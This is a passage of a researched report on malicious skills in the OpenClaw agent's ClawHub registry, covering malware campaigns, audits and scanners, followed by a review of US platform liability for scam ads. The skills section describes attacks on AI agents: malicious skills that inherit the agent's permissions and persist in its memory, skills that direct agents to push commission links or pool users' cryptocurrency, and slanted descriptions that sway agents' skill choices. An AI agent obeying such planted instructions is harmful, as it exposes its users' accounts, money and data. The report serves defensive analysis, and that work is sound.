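A permission check would also make most stolen accounts useless for this fraud, because the thief would need one that the agent's maker had approved. An agency would need proof that its client had the brand's permission. Google could still let reviewers and competitors advertise on searches for the brand, as long as their pages did not claim to offer the brand's product.

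## What do agent marketplaces check, and how well does it work?

ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, now scans every release before anyone can install it. The mass uploads of malware that filled the registry in early 2026 had largely disappeared by May. But its scanners still miss many skills that human reviewers would question, and ClawHub doesn't verify who its publishers are.

### What a skill can do

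Each skill is built around a text file called SKILL.md. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) explain in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* that an agent first sees only each skill's name and description, and loads the rest when the description seems to fit the task. The publisher writes all of this text.

An agent follows a loaded skill's instructions using its own permissions. Snyk (2026), a software security company, found that an OpenClaw skill inherits all of the agent's access to commands, files and accounts. It can also write to the agent's long-term memory, so its effects may continue after the user deletes the skill.

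Most skills need powers such as running commands or accessing the network. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the text of 64,324 ClawHub skills from June and found signs that 58% run commands and 57% access the network. A registry therefore has to judge whether the commands suit the skill's stated purpose.

Other users provide little help with that judgment. ClawHub grew from about 33,000 listings in March to 65,000 in June, when 78% of its listings had neither a star nor a comment.

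### How many skills were malicious?

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February. The security researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, including 335 from one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills had professional-looking instructions that told users to install a "prerequisite", which was malware. On Macs, the malware was AMOS, the same infostealer that Kaspersky found behind the fake Claude Code ads.

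More than half of the campaign's skills used the name of a real service, such as YouTube or Google Workspace. Legitimate skills also do this to show what they connect to, so a brand authorisation check would work less well here than for search ads. It would have caught the 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's, but a strict version would also block legitimate skills that summarise YouTube videos.

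Other audits from the same weeks gave very different rates. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, using fixed rules and AI models. It had people review hundreds of the results and confirmed 76 malicious skills. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks in language-model software and judged 49 likely to be malicious.

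| Who counted | Date | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitdefender | Early February 2026 | Not stated | Malicious payload | About 17% |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | Critical security flaw | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
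| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | ClawHub's own "malicious" verdict | 0.3% |

An audit's results depended heavily on its date. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, from the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Only a few more appeared over the next two days, and then seven accounts uploaded 386 on 31 January. An audit on 30 January would have found almost nothing, while Koi published its results one day after those uploads. By 3 February, ClawHub had removed many of the skills by hand, which probably explains much of the gap between Koi's count and Snyk's. Snyk's list of authors whose skills users should delete omits the account that had uploaded the most malware, presumably because that account's skills were already gone.

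The audits also counted different things. Snyk's 13.4% covers any critical flaw, such as a download from an unknown source, which an honest but careless publisher could introduce. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those already removed.

Copies of the same attack inflate the higher figures. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, attributes most of them to a few large campaigns, and 86% used a fake prerequisite. Outside the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's audit found six malicious skills among the remaining 2,522, or about 0.2%. The 12% figure therefore mostly reflects one group's activity that weekend.

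A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how often people download each one, so none of these rates measures it. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills from a single account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, or about 240 each. Even these counts are uncertain because, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated their download counts to appear above legitimate skills.

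### What ClawHub changed

Before February, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, which did not review skills for security. No marketplace tied listings to a verified identity, so ClawHub could not distinguish in advance between honest newcomers and the 12 accounts behind the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy CERT identified.

The marketplace could still have noticed how the uploaders behaved. One account uploaded 354 malicious skills on 31 January, which hardly any honest publisher would do in a day. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the 1,184 packages. A limit on daily uploads from new accounts would have slowed the campaign without requiring the marketplace to judge what the skills contained.

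OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first responded with a reporting tool. According to Antiy CERT, each user could originally have up to 20 active reports, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by at least three users. This works quickly, but someone with three accounts could also use it to hide a competitor's honest skill. Under OpenClaw's later rules, people who abuse the reporting system may face action against their accounts.

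The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that automated scanning followed the same month, through a partnership with Google-owned VirusTotal. Under OpenClaw's announced rules, ClawHub approved skills with a clean result, attached a warning to suspicious ones, blocked downloads of malicious ones and re-scanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that match no known malware.

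In February, the scan ran after a skill was published. By November, a new rule held each release back until it passed. This is probably the most important change, because users can no longer install a new skill before it passes the scan. OpenClaw also refuses to publish any release whose checks repeatedly fail or time out, and rejects topic labels such as "official", "verified" and "trusted", which a scammer could otherwise add to a listing.

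The rule on new accounts may have become stricter too. A user-written guide on ClawHub quotes an error message that requires a GitHub account to be at least 14 days old, though an attacker can still open accounts and wait. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) described skill signing, which would let users confirm that a file had not changed since ClawHub checked it, as still only a proposal.

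ClawHub's warnings are probably less useful than its blocks, because users will learn to ignore a warning that appears on 38% of listings. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, studied the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawHub's own review, which uses an OpenAI model, judged 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious.

### What the scanners catch

ClawHub combines several scanners because each looks for something different. VirusTotal is best at finding known malware in a skill's files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what the instructions would make an agent do. In the May data, VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector had flagged only 7% of those, but 75% of the skills judged suspicious. These figures don't show which scanner is right, because ClawHub's verdicts are based partly on the scanners'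 results.

Xiong and Zhang provide a better test. They sampled 180 skills from 276 whose files they could match exactly to the versions ClawHub had scanned. Two people with software security experience judged whether each skill raised a concern that deserved human review, without seeing the scanners' results. They then settled their disagreements.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of other skills it correctly left alone |
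| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 81% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% |
| Fixed rules | 22% | 95% |

Reviewers still had concerns about roughly 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. A concern is much broader than malice and can include an honest skill that handles private data carelessly, so the scanners may do much better against outright malware. The 276 skills were also a small group that had not changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

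Having people review whatever the scanners flag would take a lot of work. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, at least one scanner had flagged 39% of the skills that all three covered. About 26,000 of the listings visible in June dated from March, the busiest month. At that rate, spending ten minutes on each flagged skill from March would have taken about 1,700 hours, or 11 people working full time for a month.

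A narrower rule would require fewer reviewers. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged all of the malicious skills Snyk had confirmed, 10.9% of ClawHub's skills overall and none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Reviewing only the flagged skills would have taken about three full-time people in March. The 100% figure overstates how well the detector would catch new attacks, since Snyk built its rules from malicious skills it had already seen, and attackers would adapt. But the rule would at least force attackers to give up the method that most of them have used.

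Some harmful skills have passed automated screening on both ClawHub and skills.sh. Unit 42 looked for them on ClawHub between February and May 2026 and reported five that were still available, but it didn't say how many skills it had examined. OpenClaw then deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

Two of the five weren't conventional malware, and malware scanners aren't designed to find them. One posed as an adviser on overseas banks, brokers and crypto exchanges for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It told the agent to recommend about 60 products through links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the list after people had installed the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to buy a new token, which the operator had already bought at the lowest price. Requiring skills to disclose paid recommendations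 would give reviewers a simple reason to reject the first skill.

Another of the five skills was still available for download on ClawHub in mid-May, although JFrog, a software company with its own security researchers, had publicly disclosed it in March. The skill fetched its malware from the same server as the February campaign, and Koi had published that server's address. A registry can search every file for addresses already on public lists at almost no cost, and it can assign someone to read what security companies publish about the registry.

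Later figures suggest an improvement, but a smaller one than the fall from 12% to 0.3% implies. The 0.3% is close to the 0.2% that Koi found outside the main campaign. ClawHub therefore seems to have stopped single groups from flooding the registry, but there is no good evidence that smaller frauds have become rarer as a share of listings. The 0.3% also excludes any malicious skills that ClawHub's review missed. However, ClawHub blocks the skills it judges malicious, while people could install the ones Koi found.

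### When the agent chooses the skill

A person searching for a skill can look at who published it and whether the description seems too good to be true. When an agent chooses instead, it relies heavily on the description, which the publisher wrote.

Saha and colleagues tested how easily a description can sway that choice. They took 100 popular ClawHub skills for email, travel, tax, health and writing prompts, and made four copies of each that worked identically but had one extra sentence in the description. They then gave an agent a realistic task and offered it the original and one of the copies. With five tasks per skill, they ran 2,000 trials for each of four AI models. All four models preferred the copy, choosing it 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra sentence had made no difference.

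The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because real competitors also differ in what they can do, while the two skills in this test differed only in that sentence. The copies were harmless, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would choose a malicious skill. But it does show that a publisher can get an agent to choose its skill over equally good ones most of the time without improving it.

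Slanted skill descriptions also benefit publishers who aren't attackers. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that such descriptions divert work from competing skills. A publisher who describes a skill honestly would lose users to one who exaggerates, and would then have a reason to exaggerate too.

The same problem affects the registry's search results. Saha and colleagues built a model of ClawHub's ranking that accounts for downloads, and in that model slightly altered skills outranked the originals in 74% of cases. So a publisher could influence both which skills the agent sees and which one it picks.

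ClawHub's audits should catch a description that is plainly false, but a boast such as "most reliable" is hard for a scanner to check. A better defence might be for agents to choose using skill cards, the summaries ClawHub's review process already produces for each release, instead of the publisher's own descriptions. The cards are partly based on the publisher's text, so some of its slant might carry over, but they would at least describe every skill in the same style.

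Requiring the user's approval before an agent installs anything would also help if the request showed the publisher and the audit result. People who approve dozens of requests a day will stop reading them, so it would be better to ask only when a skill is new to the user or requests new permissions.

### What app stores do differently

Apple's and Google's app stores identify developers and review apps before listing them. Antiy CERT, whose colleagues helped design the checks for most Chinese phone makers' stores, describes a combination of review before listing, automated analysis, human spot checks and user reports. ClawHub now has automated analysis and user reports, but no routine human review or legal identity checks.

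Identity checks would probably help less than they seem to, for the same reason that they help less against fake ads. If a verified identity cost a criminal $300, the 12 accounts would have cost $3,600, or about $3 for each malicious package. Koi puts the rent for AMOS at $500 to $1,000 a month, so a gang that can afford the malware could probably afford the identities. An upload limit would make identity checks much more effective. If ClawHub limited each new publisher to ten skills, the same 1,184 packages would need 119 identities, at a cost of about $36,000.

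App stores have trouble with software that changes after approval. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that publishers could change what an add-on did after Amazon approved it. A browser extension that posed as DeepSeek also turned malicious through an update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found attackers cloning skills and later adding code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though one person can account for several.

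ClawHub is stricter in one respect, since it scans each new release and re-scans old ones. Neither measure helps when a skill fetches its instructions or data from the publisher's own server, as the fake financial adviser did. A registry could require each skill to contain all of its instructions, and allow outside servers to supply only data such as prices or weather.

People can also bypass every registry check by installing a skill straight from a public code repository. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR Security found imitations of popular coding-agent skills that installed a password stealer. The account that started the campaign was gone, but on 26 November AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were copies made with GitHub's copying function, and 20 belonged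 to real developers whose access the attacker had stolen.

Google has tried to solve the equivalent problem on Android phones. It planned to require developer verification in four countries from September 2026, even for apps installed from outside its store. Phones would then block ordinary installation of any app whose developer had not verified their identity. Even if the rule started on time, it would have run for only about three months by early December, too short to judge whether it reduces fraud or just moves it to stolen developer accounts.

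The same approach could work for agents, because OpenClaw and Claude Code control what happens when a user adds a skill. They could check each skill, whatever its source, against a shared list of known malicious files, and warn the user when nobody has verified its publisher. A criminal with a stolen developer account would avoid that warning, but the check could still catch a file that someone had already reported. Banning unverified publishers would be harder to justify, since many people write skills for themselves or a few colleagues and would gain nothing from proving who they are.

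## When can a platform be held liable in the United States?

In the United States, someone who loses money to a scam ad can rarely recover it from the platform that ran the ad. Section 230 of the Communications Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people publish through them. Since 2024, some judges have allowed claims about a platform's own promises or about ad text its AI tools wrote, but none of the plaintiffs in the cases below has won money yet.

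### Why the immunity covers paid ads

Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else supplied. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling by a New York judge that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that removed some bad posts ran more risk than one that removed none.

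In *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*, a 2024 post on his law blog, Eric Goldman writes that a defendant seeking Section 230 immunity traditionally has to establish that it provides or uses an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the claim concerns content from someone else.

Suppose a person who pasted the command from a fake Claude Code page sues Google. Google meets all three conditions because it runs an online service, the complaint is about a publisher's decision (running the ad or failing to block it), and a criminal wrote the ad. A judge can therefore dismiss the case before the victim sees any of Google's internal records.

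Section 230 can protect a platform even when it runs paid ads, because none of the three conditions for immunity depends on whether the platform charged for the space. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), for example, a judge dismissed claims over ads for fraudulent mobile phone subscriptions. Printed newspapers have no such immunity, but they are seldom liable for their advertisers' frauds unless they knew about them. Repealing Section 230 would therefore not be enough to make platforms liable, since a victim would still need a law that imposed a duty on the platform.

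A platform loses the immunity if it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. Courts usually ask whether it "materially contributed" to what made the content illegal. An editor who changes "Joe is not a thief" to "Joe is a thief" (an example Goldman uses) has materially contributed, but one who corrects the spelling has not. Tools that work the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers don't count as a contribution. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, this holds even if the platform knows some people use the tools to promote unlawful content.

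Section 230 also doesn't limit intellectual property law, so Anthropic could sue Google for contributing to trademark infringement even though a victim of the same ad could not sue for the fraud. The claim would be hard to win because a federal appeals court held in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) that a brand must show the platform kept serving particular sellers it knew, or had reason to know, were infringing, not just that it was generally aware of counterfeits. Google could probably defeat most such claims by removing each ad when Anthropic reported it.

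### Suing over the platform's own promise

The most successful way around Section 230 so far has been to sue over a platform's promise to its users. In 2021 Christopher Calise and other Facebook users sued Meta over scam ads. Calise had lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine assembly kit, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Facebook removed the advertiser after he complained, but the advertiser returned under a new name.

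The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on the case in June 2024. For each claim, it asked where Meta's alleged duty came from and what the duty would require Meta to do. The users' negligence claim failed because Meta could avoid liability only by vetting other people's ads, which is a publisher's work. Their claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition also failed. Their contract claim survived because a duty based on Meta's own promise to act against scams is separate from its role as a publisher.

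The court also rejected the argument that Meta lost its immunity by seeking out advertisers in China, though the users alleged that around 30% of them posted fraudulent ads. It regarded the sales effort as neutral because most of those advertisers were honest. Goldman infers that a platform could sell one illegal ad for every two legal ones and keep its immunity.

The case then went back to a trial judge, Jeffrey White, to decide whether Meta had promised anything. Meta wrote in its terms of service that it "will take appropriate action" if it learns of harmful content or conduct, and in its community standards that it removes content that defrauds people. In September 2025 White held that these were definite promises and that the users had plausibly alleged Meta broke them. Goldman's post *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* quotes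 White's reasons, which include claims that Meta told staff to ignore known scam accounts and let scammers reopen closed accounts. White also refused to enforce a clause limiting Meta's liability because it left users with too little to gain from suing.

In January 2026 White gave Meta permission to appeal before trial, and the appeal, No. 26-1660, is pending at the Ninth Circuit. Meta argues that its community standards bind users and not Meta, that the terms express only aspirations, and that a free service may reasonably disclaim responsibility for what others post. Tech Justice Law, joined by five other consumer and advertising watchdog groups, replies in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that "will" expresses a commitment and that Meta gave concrete examples of what it would do. The groups add that the disclaimer covers other people's content, whereas the users are suing over Meta's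 own failure to act on that content.

Each reading has support from a federal judge in the same district. In the *Bouck* case, Judge Richard Seeborg found that Meta's terms mainly create duties for users and mention fraud prevention "only in aspirational terms". The federal courts also conflict with California's state courts. In the week of the 2024 *Calise* ruling, a state appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Google against a contract claim over animal abuse videos on YouTube. A Californian's chances may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

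Even if Calise wins, Meta's promise will protect few of the people who click on fake agents. It applies only once Meta learns of a scam, so, like notice and action, it does not protect the first victims. Google's and Microsoft's users would need a similar promise from those companies. Meta could also end such suits by rewriting its terms, but it would then have to tell its users that it makes no such promise.

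The judges in the 2024 ruling also suggested that the users might have fared better if they had sued Meta for failing to warn them, because a company can issue a warning without vetting or removing anything. A search engine is unusually well placed to warn people about fake agents because it has a record of the clicks it sold. If Google took down an ad that led to an infostealer, it could tell everyone who had clicked on it while signed in to change their passwords, and some would get the message before a thief used the stolen data. But Goldman points out that failure-to-warn claims have generally failed because the plaintiffs couldn't show the "special relationship" with the platform that creates a duty to warn.

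### When the platform's AI writes the ad

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money in a "pump and dump", in which criminals buy a cheap stock, persuade others to buy so that the price rises, and then sell. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that the ads used well-known business figures such as Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images from an advertiser's draft.

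On 24 March 2026 Seeborg ruled that, if this was true, Section 230 did not protect Meta. He gave the example of a scammer who asks the tool for an ad promising huge weekly returns. The tool might add a line the scammer never wrote, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He treated such lines as Meta's own creation.

Seeborg also dismissed Meta's argument that it didn't know about the fraud because software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Even a quick look would have aroused suspicion, he wrote, and Meta had chosen to have software do the review. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, objects that Seeborg did not address the hard question of when a company "knows" what its software has processed. The answer matters for ad platforms because Google's software now reviews most new search ads, and a person may never see them.

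Baran and colleagues think the ruling is open to challenge, since an AI tool works the same way for honest and dishonest users and earlier courts had called such tools neutral. They also explain that a platform that only contributes to an ad is liable only if it knew about the fraud, while one that counts as the ad's creator can be directly liable under laws that don't require intent, such as the false advertising ban in the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute. Consumers can't sue under that ban, but a business that loses sales or reputation can, so the rule would help Anthropic more than the person who installed a counterfeit Claude.

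Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. The plaintiffs, whose likenesses the scammers had used in fake endorsements, argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had created the false content and Meta's systems for distributing it were neutral. By the same reasoning, Google would not lose immunity just because its auction placed a fake agent above the real one.

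*Bouck* ended in June. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most state-law class actions that blame false statements for a purchase of nationally traded securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the ads, the case was about its own false statements. Seeborg agreed, reasoning that if the statements mattered to the investors' decision, the 1998 law applied, and if the statements didn't matter, there was no claim. Another judge used the same reasoning in July to dismiss two more pump-and-dump suits.

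The June ruling would not affect victims of fake agents, who bought software or installed it for free. They would rely on the March ruling, but it doesn't bind other judges and fits these cases poorly. Google sells tools that write ad text, so a victim might be able to show that one of them wrote a misleading headline. But the malicious command was on the landing page, which Google didn't write.

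Meta has since changed its contract with advertisers. Citing the trade magazine Adweek, Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that the new terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for anything Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, even through features that Meta switched on itself. Rijo could not access Meta's text to check the wording.

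Such a clause settles who pays between Meta and its advertisers. It can't take away the rights of a victim who never agreed to it, and it doesn't change who wrote the ad, which is what Section 230 depends on. It is also of little use if the scammer it makes responsible has disappeared. Owners of hijacked accounts may be the most exposed, if Meta tries to hold them to the terms for ads that a thief bought.

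### Suits by governments and consumer groups

Section 230 is also an obstacle for governments, because it has no exception for civil suits by states. They try to avoid it by suing over a platform's own conduct and statements. The US Virgin Islands was the first to do this, in December 2025. According to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, the complaint alleges that Meta knowingly profited from fraudulent ads while misleading the public about safety. VI Consortium (2026) reports that the territory is relying on two consumer protection statutes and seeking penalties, an injunction and the surrender of profits.

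Santa Clara County in California then filed a similar suit, and on 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to *RI Attorney General Neronha Sues Meta For Fraudulent Advertisements* (Now 93.3, 2026). Rhode Island's suit challenges Meta's alleged tolerance of widespread scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The state also alleges that Meta helped to create the ads (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*), which resembles the argument that worked in *Bouck* in March. The 1998 securities law is less of a danger here because it targets private class actions.

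A ruling in April 2026 may help these cases. Massachusetts's highest court let the state's attorney general pursue claims that Instagram's design harms children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). A court could similarly treat the protection Meta gave its large Chinese agencies as Meta's own design choice. Meta would reply that a rule about when to take down ads is a publishing decision, and *Calise* supports that reply.

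Private suits also continue. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, in April 2026. In September, three people sued Meta over ads for fraudulent crypto schemes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). Most crypto tokens are not nationally traded securities, so the September suit may avoid the law that ended *Bouck*.

Platforms also now have more to lose if a judge rejects their Section 230 defence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to hear Meta's early appeal in a case about harm to young users. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies must now wait for the trial court to finish before appealing. Calise's case reached the appeals court early only because White allowed it. Other platforms may have to hand over internal documents before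 they can appeal, which gives them a reason to settle.

### Marketplaces

The closest precedent for a counterfeit agent in a marketplace is *Diep v. Apple* (2024). The plaintiffs had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Apple's decision to list the app but not Apple's own statements about how safe its store was. The ruling doesn't bind later courts, and Goldman questions whether it is still good law after *Calise*.

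If it did, a registry's safety labels could create more liability than its listings, because a label that wrongly marks a harmful skill as safe would be the registry's own statement. OpenClaw's warning that an audit is "not a guarantee" would make a lawsuit over such a label harder to win. Registries could then reduce their liability through cautious wording as well as careful checks.

The main federal duties on marketplaces come from the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023. It applies to sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. A marketplace must collect and verify these sellers' bank, tax and contact details, suspend those who don't provide them, and show buyers the name and contact details of larger sellers. It must also give shoppers a way to report suspicious activity. Section 230 doesn't block these duties, because they require the marketplace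 to check who its sellers are, not to judge what they write.

The first case under the Act was against the shopping site Temu, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $2 million. The government alleged that Temu had not given shoppers an adequate way to report suspicious activity and had not clearly displayed the required details about some sellers. The government did not have to show that any seller had committed fraud. This makes the law easy to enforce, but it also means that compliance is weak evidence of how much fraud remains.

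The Act doesn't cover agent marketplaces because it applies only to tangible goods, not software. Free skills also produce no sales to count towards its threshold. Congress could extend the Act by counting installs instead of sales. However, a threshold of 200 installs would still let a new publisher harm 200 people before any check, and a criminal with many accounts could keep each one below the threshold.

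### What the SCAM Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), or SCAM Act, would give US platforms a direct duty to prevent fraudulent ads. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026. A platform would break the law if it accepted payment for a fraudulent or deceptive ad, displayed the ad, and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

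Before running any paid ad, a platform would have to verify the advertiser's legal name, physical location and government-issued identification. If the advertiser is a business, the platform would need documents showing that the company exists and how the person buying the ad is connected to it. The platform would also need measures against stolen and false identities, a programme to detect impersonation, automated and manual fraud detection, and a clear tool for reporting ads.

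The platform would have 72 hours to investigate an ad after someone reports it or the platform's own systems flag it. It would then have 24 hours to tell the person who reported the ad what it decided and, if the ad breaks the law, to remove it. A fraudulent ad could therefore stay up for 96 hours after a report without breaching the deadlines, six times as long as Anthropic took to remove the fake Homebrew page after AdGuard's report.

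A platform could submit its programme to the FTC for approval. The law would presume that the platform had taken reasonable steps if the FTC approved the programme and the platform could show that it was following it and giving it enough resources. In practice, the approved programme would define the platform's duty. The FTC may struggle with this role. FedScoop's *House advances bill putting 'undermined' FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (2026) reports a senior Democrat's doubts about whether a weakened FTC can lead on scams.

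The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the Act. Victims could also sue for their actual losses, and a judge could triple the award if the platform acted willfully or knowingly. The platform would have to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, which is essential when losses are as small as Calise's $49.

Section 230(c)(1) would not apply to violations of the Act. Aschettino's *Congress Targets Scam Ads on Social Platforms* describes the bill as aimed at the sale of ad space and not at speech, so that it avoids a direct conflict with Section 230. But the bill's text makes displaying the ad unlawful, so it needs the explicit exception to work. The exception is narrow. Victims who sued under state law would still face Section 230, and platforms would keep their separate protection under Section 230(c)(2) for removing content in good faith. An honest developer whose ads a platform blocked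 by mistake would gain no new rights.

### Testing the bill on a fake agent

The bill would miss most of the known fake agents because its definition of an "online platform" covers only a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", such as a social network. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube fit this definition. Google Search and Bing, which carried nearly all the ads for counterfeit agents that researchers have described, don't seem to fit, since they mainly direct people to other websites. A court might look at Google as a whole because it owns YouTube, but the definition applies to each website or service and not to the company behind it.

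| Fraud | Mainly a forum for user content? | Paid ad? | Would the bill apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Claude Code ad on Google Search | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Fake Claude Desktop ad on Bing | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Air AI's ads on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious skill on ClawHub | Arguably | No | No |
| Fake Perplexity extension in the Chrome Web Store | Probably not | No | No |

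Air AI is the exception, but the identity checks wouldn't have stopped it because it used its own name. The bill lets the FTC decide whether fraud detection must include checking promised earnings. It defines "deceptive" as involving a material falsehood likely to cause a consumer financial harm. False earnings claims clearly meet that standard, and the FTC treated Air AI's small-business customers as people it could protect.

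Congress could close the gap by covering any service that sells ads to the public, perhaps above a certain size to spare small websites. The fake Claude Code ads would then fall under the Act, but the identity checks would still miss front companies and hijacked accounts. The requirement to detect impersonation would matter more. The bill doesn't define it, so the FTC could decide that a platform must check whether an advertiser has permission to offer Claude Code before running the ad.

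Free listings would need a separate rule, because deleting the payment condition would expose every forum and code-sharing site to suits over what its users post.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has bipartisan support but has made little progress. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists seven cosponsors through April 2026. Including Senator Gallego, the bill's backers are four Democrats and four Republicans. A statement from Gallego's office includes praise from the American Bankers Association. Banks have an interest in the bill because they already reimburse some fraud victims.

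Modern Action, another tracker, lists the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced as the latest Senate action. The House version, the *Safeguarding Consumers from Advertising Misconduct Act* (2026), dates from 12 February. It was not on the agenda that House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats published for a July hearing on consumer protection. That agenda did include a bill to create a federal task force on scams, and the House has since advanced that bill. Both versions of the SCAM Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

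States may act first. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes the SAFE Platforms Act, a model bill for state legislatures, as part of a campaign to make platforms verify advertisers before running their ads. A state can't override a federal immunity, so the wording would matter. Under the *Calise* test, a duty to vet the content of ads would probably fail, but a duty to check the buyer's identity has a better chance because a platform can do that without reading the ad. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar distinction in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), when it let the city penalise rental sites for taking bookings for unregistered homes, though Goldman thinks the sites had to monitor their listings to comply.

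### The case for keeping the immunity

Goldman objects to these suits mainly because a platform often can't tell from an ad alone that it is a scam. Calise's kit and another plaintiff's disappointing cuckoo clock looked like ordinary products, and a third plaintiff lost his car when he met a stranger to swap vehicles. Facebook saw none of those transactions. Goldman argues that any system that lets people place their own ads will carry some fraud, so holding Meta liable for broken deals would make it the insurer of them all.

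This argument is strong for ordinary shopping scams but much weaker for counterfeit agents. Before anyone clicked, Google could see that a nutrition company's account was offering a coding tool, or that an ad for Claude Code led to a Squarespace page. It didn't need to follow the transaction to detect the mismatch.

Liability could also make platforms refuse honest advertisers. Suppose a new software company wants to spend $50 on ads, and the platform sees a 1% chance that the program is malware that would cost victims $10,000. If the platform had to pay every loss, its expected liability would be $100, twice what it would earn, so it would turn away a company that is 99% likely to be honest. The SCAM Act avoids much of this problem because a platform that takes reasonable steps isn't liable. An outside firm quoted Meta about $20 for each identity check, and at that price the ad would still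 be worth selling. The cost would matter most for small advertisers, since $20 is 40% of a $50 campaign but a tiny share of a large one.

Goldman also argues that much of Section 230's value is procedural, because it lets a platform end a case early and cheaply. If a plaintiff could defeat the immunity by alleging that the platform knew about a scam, or by finding a promise in its terms, almost every case would go further, and platforms would pay lawyers even in cases they eventually won. *Bouck* supports this concern, since the plaintiffs got past Section 230 and still lost within three months.

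But early dismissal also keeps evidence from coming out. Journalists, not courts, revealed Meta's 95% threshold for banning suspected fraudsters and its estimate of what it earned from scam ads. If Meta profits from ads that its own systems flag, victims can usually prove it only with documents they have no right to see until a judge lets the case proceed. A law could limit the cost of letting more cases proceed by allowing suits only where the platform had specific warning signs, such as an earlier report about the same page.

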